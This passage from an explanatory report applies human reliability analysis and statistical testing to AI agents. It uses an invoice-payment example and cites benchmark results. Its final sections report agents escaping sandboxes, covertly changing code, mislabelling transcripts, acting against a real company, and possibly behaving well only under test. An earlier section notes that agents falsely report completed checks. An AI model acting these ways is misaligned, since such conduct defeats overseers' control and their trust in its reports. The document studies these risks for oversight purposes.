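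Several checkers that rely on the same source amount to a single check. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a program that sees only the checkers' reports cannot distinguish independent confirmation from repetition of the same source. If a customer database lists the wrong address, five models that consult it will all approve the shipment, but a phone call to the customer could reveal the mistake.

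### Human reviewers

Human reviewers do not share a model's training, but their time is expensive, so an organisation has to choose what they review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice with 16 agents and 750 audits of patient records. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level. In the paper's scheme, a program accepts confident verdicts and sends the rest to a clinician.

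They chose a confidence threshold for each agent on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified if there was 95% confidence that the agent and clinician together were at least 76% accurate.

| Agent | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to a clinician | Estimated accuracy with review | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
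| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its stated confidence was a poorer guide to which verdicts were right. Given one right and one wrong verdict, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4 about 60%. If the program had picked Sonnet 5's cases for review at random, it would have had to send roughly three-quarters of them to reach the same accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different levels of confidence, and none worked as a threshold for choosing which cases to review, so it qualified only when every case went to a clinician.

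Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, without having clinicians review anything in the study. Under that assumption, no threshold could raise the combined accuracy above 90%. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would need them to be right at least 80.5%.

The assumption is what THERP calls zero dependence, and it is probably optimistic. Cases that an agent is unsure about are likely to be hard for a clinician too, and automation bias could lead the clinician to accept a wrong verdict. Reviewers also never see the agent's confident mistakes, and about 16% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts that skipped review were wrong.

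### Procedures and checklists

Pilots handle emergencies with read-and-do checklists. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same kind of work. The agent acted as the monitoring pilot in a simulated light aircraft, reading instruments and setting switches while someone else flew. The 73 tasks included restarting an engine in flight, and 12 models attempted each task three times. A run succeeded only if it met every goal drawn from the aircraft's handbook without breaking a safety rule.

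The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs and on all three attempts in 53.4% of tasks. If every task had been equally difficult, the second figure would have been about 38%, so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs across all models, the agent achieved the critical goals, such as getting the engine running, but left other required items undone. Only 20 failed runs completed every goal but broke a safety rule.

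The agents had no handbook or checklist, so they were like a crew working from memory. The results do suggest that a checklist would help. Models left out steps that they carried out in other runs of the same task, so they knew the steps but did not apply them consistently, and checklists are designed to catch such lapses. Other errors came from reasoning that is sensible for aircraft in general but contradicts the handbook for that aircraft. Several models reasoned the same way, so a vote between them might well have confirmed the error, while the right page of the handbook would have corrected it.

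The Towers of Hanoi run shows that a model can follow a short written procedure very reliably when it rereads the procedure at every step, as a pilot does with a read-and-do checklist. An instruction that the model reads only once can lose its effect within a few turns, as Anthropic's reminder of the permitted scope did with Claude Mythos 5. A program that presents each checklist item when it is due should therefore work better than a long list at the start of the task, though neither experiment compared the two.

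A checklist also has to be complete. Once an agent meets an activity's requirements, the survival game ASIWorld shows it a description, a progress counter and hints for the next step. Lin and colleagues divide the 37 pieces of a house into four stages, from foundation to furniture, and treat the door lock separately, as home security. Two of the five agents forgot the lock, and the counter could still have correctly shown 37 of 37 for their houses. Five houses are too few to estimate an omission rate, but making the lock the 38th item would be an easy way to prevent the error.

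An agent should not mark its own checklist items complete, because agents, like airline captains, sometimes report checks they never made. Lin and colleagues scored the agents from the game server's records instead of the agents' accounts. A checklist for agents can work the same way, with a program reading the state of the lock, file or bank account before marking the item complete.

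## Can the calculation predict and bound an agent's failure rate?

Suppose a company is considering having an AI agent pay its suppliers' invoices. It first wants a forecast of how often a payment will go wrong and an upper limit on that rate. The error probabilities in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them on a real agent.

### One task through the whole method

An analyst might use the agent's logs to divide the job into six steps. After each step, a second model checks the work, and the agent fixes any error the checker catches. The checker would miss 20% of errors if its misses were independent of the agent's errors. If they are highly dependent, THERP's formula raises the miss rate to (1 + 0.2) ÷ 2, or 60%.

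| Step | Error probability | Left by an independent checker | Left by a highly dependent checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the amount and bank details | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Match the invoice to an order | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Confirm that the goods arrived | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Decide whether a discount applies | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| Enter the payment | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Record it in the accounts | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
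| **Whole task fails** | **9.6%** | **2.0%** | **5.9%** |

Without a checker, the probability that the whole task fails is

1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.98) = 0.096

The table also shows how much different improvements would help. Without a checker, halving the error probability of the discount decision, the riskiest step, lowers the failure rate only from 9.6% to 8.2%. With a dependent checker, making the checker independent lowers the failure rate from 5.9% to 2.0%. If a highly dependent checker never erred on its own, the failure rate would still be 4.9%.

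The calculation accounts for working conditions by multiplying the error probabilities they affect. If scanned invoices triple the chance of misreading the bank details, the three failure rates become 11.4%, 2.4% and 7.0%. If each of the six error probabilities could be wrong by a factor of three, as the THERP handbook usually assumes, the failure rate without a checker could be anywhere from 3.3% to 27%.

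### What repeated runs can measure

The company can narrow that range by testing each step separately. It gives the agent 1,000 different invoices with all the earlier steps done correctly and records how often the agent gets the step wrong. A step with a true error probability of 1% would produce about ten errors, giving a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Repeating the trials with scanned invoices would measure the multiplier for scans.

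The 6,000 trials should also produce about 100 errors, which the company can pass to the checker. If the checker misses 60 of them, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 50% to 69%. The analyst no longer needs THERP's dependence levels, because the company has measured the probability that the checker fails when the agent has failed.

Other inputs are harder to measure. The chance that an error does harm depends on people and systems outside the test, such as an accountant who notices a missing entry at the end of the month. Only records from real use can show how often they catch errors. The trials also count only the errors that the analyst thought to look for. For example, they would miss an agent that pays the right supplier the right amount but emails the supplier's bank details to a stranger, because the table has no row for that error.

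For a single fixed task, the company could run the whole task 1,000 times instead of testing each step separately. That takes about as much computing as the 6,000 step trials and estimates the overall failure rate about as precisely. The step trials also show where failures arise, what a change would achieve, and what to expect from other tasks that use the same steps.

### Testing the forecast

The company should write down its forecast before running the whole task. If the true failure rate is exactly 9.6%, 1,000 complete runs without a checker will produce between about 78 and 114 failures 95% of the time. The forecast comes from limited trials, so an observed rate from about 7% to 12% would be consistent with it. With a checker, 1,000 runs would easily distinguish the two cases in the table, which predict about 20 and 59 failures.

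Passing this test shows that the steps combine as the formula assumes, but only on the task where the company measured them. A stricter test uses a new task, such as having the agent pay three invoices in one run. If errors on different invoices are independent, the chance that at least one payment goes wrong is 1 − 0.904³, or 26%. A lower observed rate would suggest that errors cluster, perhaps because an agent that misunderstands the discount rule gets all three invoices wrong. A higher rate would suggest that an early error makes later ones more likely, as happened when Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in a model's running total.

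Either outcome would be informative, and a forecast within a few percentage points would be far better than human reliability analysts have usually managed. But the forecast would be for a failure rate of about one in ten, and companies want upper limits on much rarer failures.

### How many clean runs does a limit take?

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the company needs enough clean runs that an agent failing at rate p would complete them all only 5% of the time:

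n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The last column gives the time for one agent that takes ten minutes per run.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs required | Agent time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5.7 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 57 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 57,000 years |

A thousand agents working in parallel could complete the three million runs in three weeks. But 3 ÷ p runs are enough only if none of them fails. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 ÷ p, and an agent that only just meets the target will almost always fail the test. To have a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, an agent needs a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the company wants to demonstrate. The invoice agent with an independent checker has only about a 1 in 400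 chance of completing even 300 runs without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, looked at the same problem from the point of view of someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability. After a clean test of length t₀, that person's probability of a further clean period of length t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 3,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 3,000 are also clean is one half, and the chance for the next 300,000 is about 1%. A repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so the repaired program needs more clean runs to rebuild confidence in it. For an agent, a new model or a rewritten prompt is this kind of change. A company can do 3,000 runs after every update, but probably not three million.

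### The argument against testing alone

Littlewood and Strigini point out that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is not extravagant. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to demonstrate such a rate by testing. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. At that rate, testing one copy would take more than a million years to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

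Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the required testing enough. Common faults show up early, so those that remain cause failures less and less often. Extrapolating from six programs that other researchers had debugged, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

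An engineer might instead combine parts that are each reliable enough to test, as human reliability analysis does. Butler and Finelli's example is three versions of a program that vote once a second, each wrong one time in a million. If they fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority during an hour is about one in 93 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

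Testing cannot easily settle where in that range the true value lies. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would estimate three joint failures per 100 million hours, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher. Experiments can therefore disprove independence but can't confirm it at very low failure rates.

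The invoice agent has the same problem. If it errs on 1% of invoices and two checkers each miss 1% of errors, multiplying gives one undetected error per million invoices. The company could measure each of the three figures with a few thousand trials. But if the checkers tend to miss the errors the agent makes, the true rate could be as high as 1%. Showing that it is one in a million would take the three million clean runs that the calculation was supposed to avoid.

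Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They recalled having paraphrased the aviation industry's software standard as demanding a very low failure probability but accepting other, insufficient evidence, since nobody can prove that a program achieves that probability. Some readers called this a caricature. Meanwhile, the requirements had grown stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to fail no more than once in ten million demands, and the one proposed for a newer British design no more than once in a billion.

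### An exception for rare tasks

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which matters more for agents than it did for flight controls. If a system acts rarely and engineers can test it quickly, they may be able to test enough cases to establish its failure rate. If a system handled one input a month and each input took a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing could establish a failure rate that would take over a million years to establish for a flight computer. Butler and Finelli thought this exception was of little use, since few real-time systems act that rarely and each test must also include checking the answer.

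Many jobs for agents come up rarely. Suppose a company calls on an agent once a year to respond to a type of emergency, and wants it to cause less than one failure per billion hours. A year has about 8,800 hours, so the agent may fail about once in 114,000 calls. Demonstrating this takes about 342,000 runs without a failure, which 1,000 agents working in parallel could finish in two and a half days at ten minutes per run.

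Once the number of runs is no longer the obstacle, confidence depends on whether the test set-up resembles reality and whether the "oracle", the person or program that decides if each result is correct, can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011 about testing on cheap computers. If the oracle notices only half of all failures, 342,000 apparently clean runs support a failure-rate limit twice as high as the company wanted. The runs put no limit on any kind of failure that the oracle never notices. For an agent's work, the oracle is often another language model, which may share the agent's blind spots.

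They also object to readers who attribute to them a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect about it and the confidence they want. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, takes a similar position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case.

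### Ways to narrow the gap

Step-level data help most when most of the risk comes from one short step. If entering a payment takes ten seconds and the whole job takes ten minutes, the company can test that step 60 times as often with the same computing. Running 300,000 trials without a failure would take five weeks of agent time instead of 5.7 years. The resulting limit on the step's failure rate holds only when the agent reaches the step in a state like those in the trials. If the agent has misread the invoice or carries a long record of its own mistakes, the limit may not apply.

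*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes HIP-LLM, which estimates the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. The method sorts tasks into kinds and uses results on related kinds to help estimate the failure rate of a kind with few test runs. It then weights each kind by its share of real use. If the invoice agent fails on 1% of domestic invoices and 5% of foreign ones, its overall failure rate is 1.4% when a tenth of the invoices are foreign and 3% when half are.

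The method also starts from a range of opinions, whereas most Bayesian methods start from one. In a simplified version for the invoice agent, suppose the company's experts think that the agent fails on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 invoices, and that their opinion deserves as much weight as 100 to 1,000 test runs. The agent then completes 3,000 test runs without a failure.

| | Most optimistic starting opinion | Most pessimistic starting opinion |
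|---|---|---|
| Estimated failure rate after 3,000 clean runs | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Chance that the next 1,000 invoices all go right | 97% | 11% |
| Same chance after 30,000 clean runs | 99.7% | 73% |

Even after 3,000 runs without a failure, the estimated failure rate depends mostly on what the experts believed beforehand. A method that started from one opinion would have given a single figure without showing this dependence. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion for conventional software, where a short test can support a very low failure rate only if the assessor already believed the rate was very low.

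Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried HIP-LLM on coding and reading questions that their four models answered correctly between 42% and 91% of the time, so its performance when failures are very rare is untested. They also assume that each task starts in a fresh session, and say the method doesn't cover agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools. An analyst can partly avoid this problem by counting a whole run as one trial, as engineers do for nuclear protection software that reads a continuous stream of sensor data. The invoice agent would then have to start each invoice with no memory of the last.

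Rare failures are also easier to study when an analyst knows which situations provoke them. For example, 69% of Anthropic's reruns of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident ended in action against the real company. If a situation like that arose once in 10,000 runs, it would cause a failure about once in 14,500 runs. A hundred reruns from the right starting point are enough to estimate the 69%, while an ordinary test would need tens of thousands of runs to reveal the failure. The method covers only situations that someone has already found.

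Searching old records can find incidents that went unnoticed at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a group of runs that had internet access. The company found a fourth incident among them in August and then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

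This is reassuring, but it gives no failure rate. In July, Anthropic knew of six runs with break-ins, which is one in 80 million of the larger collection and one in 23,500 of the runs that might have reached the internet. Calculating an error probability requires the number of opportunities for the error, and most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered none. The search found all four known incidents, but that shows, with 95% confidence, only that it catches more than about 47% of such incidents, so it could have missed others.

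### Limits on the harm

The company can limit its losses without knowing the agent's failure rate. If its bank refuses payments over $500 and accepts no more than 200 a day from the agent, the company can lose at most $100,000 a day, even if every payment is wrong.

The company then has to trust the bank's control instead of the agent. This is usually better because the control is a small program that compares two numbers and doesn't read anything the agent writes. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought mathematical proof might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood programs, but they knew of none that qualified. Modern proof tools make such proofs more practical for a program as simple as a payment limit.

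Such a control can still fail if it is misconfigured, as happened with internet access in the Anthropic incidents. The error affects every run under that configuration, so an analyst should count it once per configuration, not as a small independent risk on each run.

Limits on harm also need a sensible measure of harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* scores an agent's safety by multiplying how often it breaks a rule by how severe the violations are. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall average, because averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. But their severity scale is too narrow. It runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a severe one, so four small overpayments could count as much as the loss of a company's accounts database.

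### How many nines does an agent need?

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper*, a post about the same research, that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks needs a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%. Below that level, they say, it matters whether failures are predictable and whether people can fix them. They expect each additional nine to be about as hard to gain as the one before, and doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach the required rate. They concede that they could be wrong, and that agents would reach perfect reliability within three years if the current trend continued in a straight line.

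Suppose the invoice agent handles 200 invoices a day. At the 98% success rate calculated with an independent checker, four payments a day go wrong. At 99.9%, one goes wrong every five days, and at 99.999%, one every 500 days. The six steps produce about one error per ten invoices, so the checks could miss at most 1 error in 100 to reach 99.9%, and 1 in 10,000 to reach 99.999%. A highly dependent checker misses too many errors to reach either rate.

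Success rates this high already exist for narrow work such as the Towers of Hanoi run. The doubt concerns tasks with many acceptable answers.

But many safe systems contain unreliable parts. Airliners rarely crash, although their crews make errors on most flights. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing cannot show that avionics software is reliable enough, but asks whether safe systems need ultra reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini add that people already fail often at some jobs, so a surgical robot that was only moderately dependable might still reduce the risk to patients. Rabanser and colleagues partly agree, since they would accept lower reliability from an assistant whose output a person reviews.

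The reliability requirement applies to the whole system, and the agent's share of it depends on what surrounds the agent, which is a good reason to reject a universal figure such as 99.9%. But a company that relies on this argument has to show that its safeguards catch the agent's errors, and Butler and Finelli's objection applies to that evidence if the safeguard is another language model. An agent's errors can also be harder to catch in time, because it can send a payment or delete a file in a single call, while a flight crew that sets the wrong altitude usually has minutes to notice.

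### Operators who are not trying to do the task

Everything so far assumes that the agent is trying to pay the invoices correctly. Human reliability analysis makes the same assumption about people and leaves out deliberate harm, which nuclear plants handle separately through security staff and background checks on reactor operators.

The line is harder to draw for agents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents separately on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and on how deceptive it was. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox to finish a task may score high on the first scale and low on the second. Human reliability analysis could treat this as a badly judged shortcut, but it has no category for an agent that also hides what it did. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed such behaviour in simulations, where agents covertly changed code and mislabelled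 transcripts to influence what happened later.

Mislabelling is an especially awkward problem for the method because the error probabilities in the table of six steps would come from judgements of whether an agent's runs succeeded, and companies often use models to make those judgements. If a model passes or fails runs for reasons other than whether they succeeded, the error counts will be wrong, and nobody can predict whether they will be too high or too low.

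One response is to give deliberate misbehaviour a separate rate and add it to the rate of ordinary errors. *Probability Priors*, from the anonymous website Delegation Risk Framework, does this with placeholder values of 20% for accidents and 14% for "defection" by agents, and labels the second figure speculative. In the invoice example, if the agent diverted one payment in 1,000 and hid this from the checker, the failure rate would rise only from 2.0% to 2.1%. But if the company improved the checker until it missed just 1% of honest errors, uncaught honest errors would fall to 0.1% and the diverted payments would be half of all failures.

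Even this calculation treats a deliberate act as a random event with a steady rate. An agent that meant to divert payments could wait for invoices that nobody checks, so the checker's miss rate on honest errors would not apply. It could also behave well whenever it suspected a test, and then no number of clean test runs would bound how often it misbehaved in real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) raises models' awareness of being tested as a question about its standard evaluations. OpenAI supplements those evaluations with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

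Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) analyses the risk of deliberate misbehaviour by its models. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment that might remain. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. To support the second claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to misbehave, a review of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. The analysis resembles a nuclear risk assessment, in which several barriers would all have to fail before a catastrophe occurred. But no catastrophe of this kind has happened, so the evidence for each barrier consists of arguments rather than a ratio of errors to opportunities.

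METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the models' training or Anthropic's safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

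This reasoning reverses an assumption of human reliability analysis. In THERP, a skilled operator fails less often than a novice, and a better model would likewise lower all six error probabilities in the invoice table. If the danger is that the agent works against the company, more skill increases the danger, because the agent could do more harm and hide it better. METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low will therefore weaken as the models improve, even while every measured error rate falls. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
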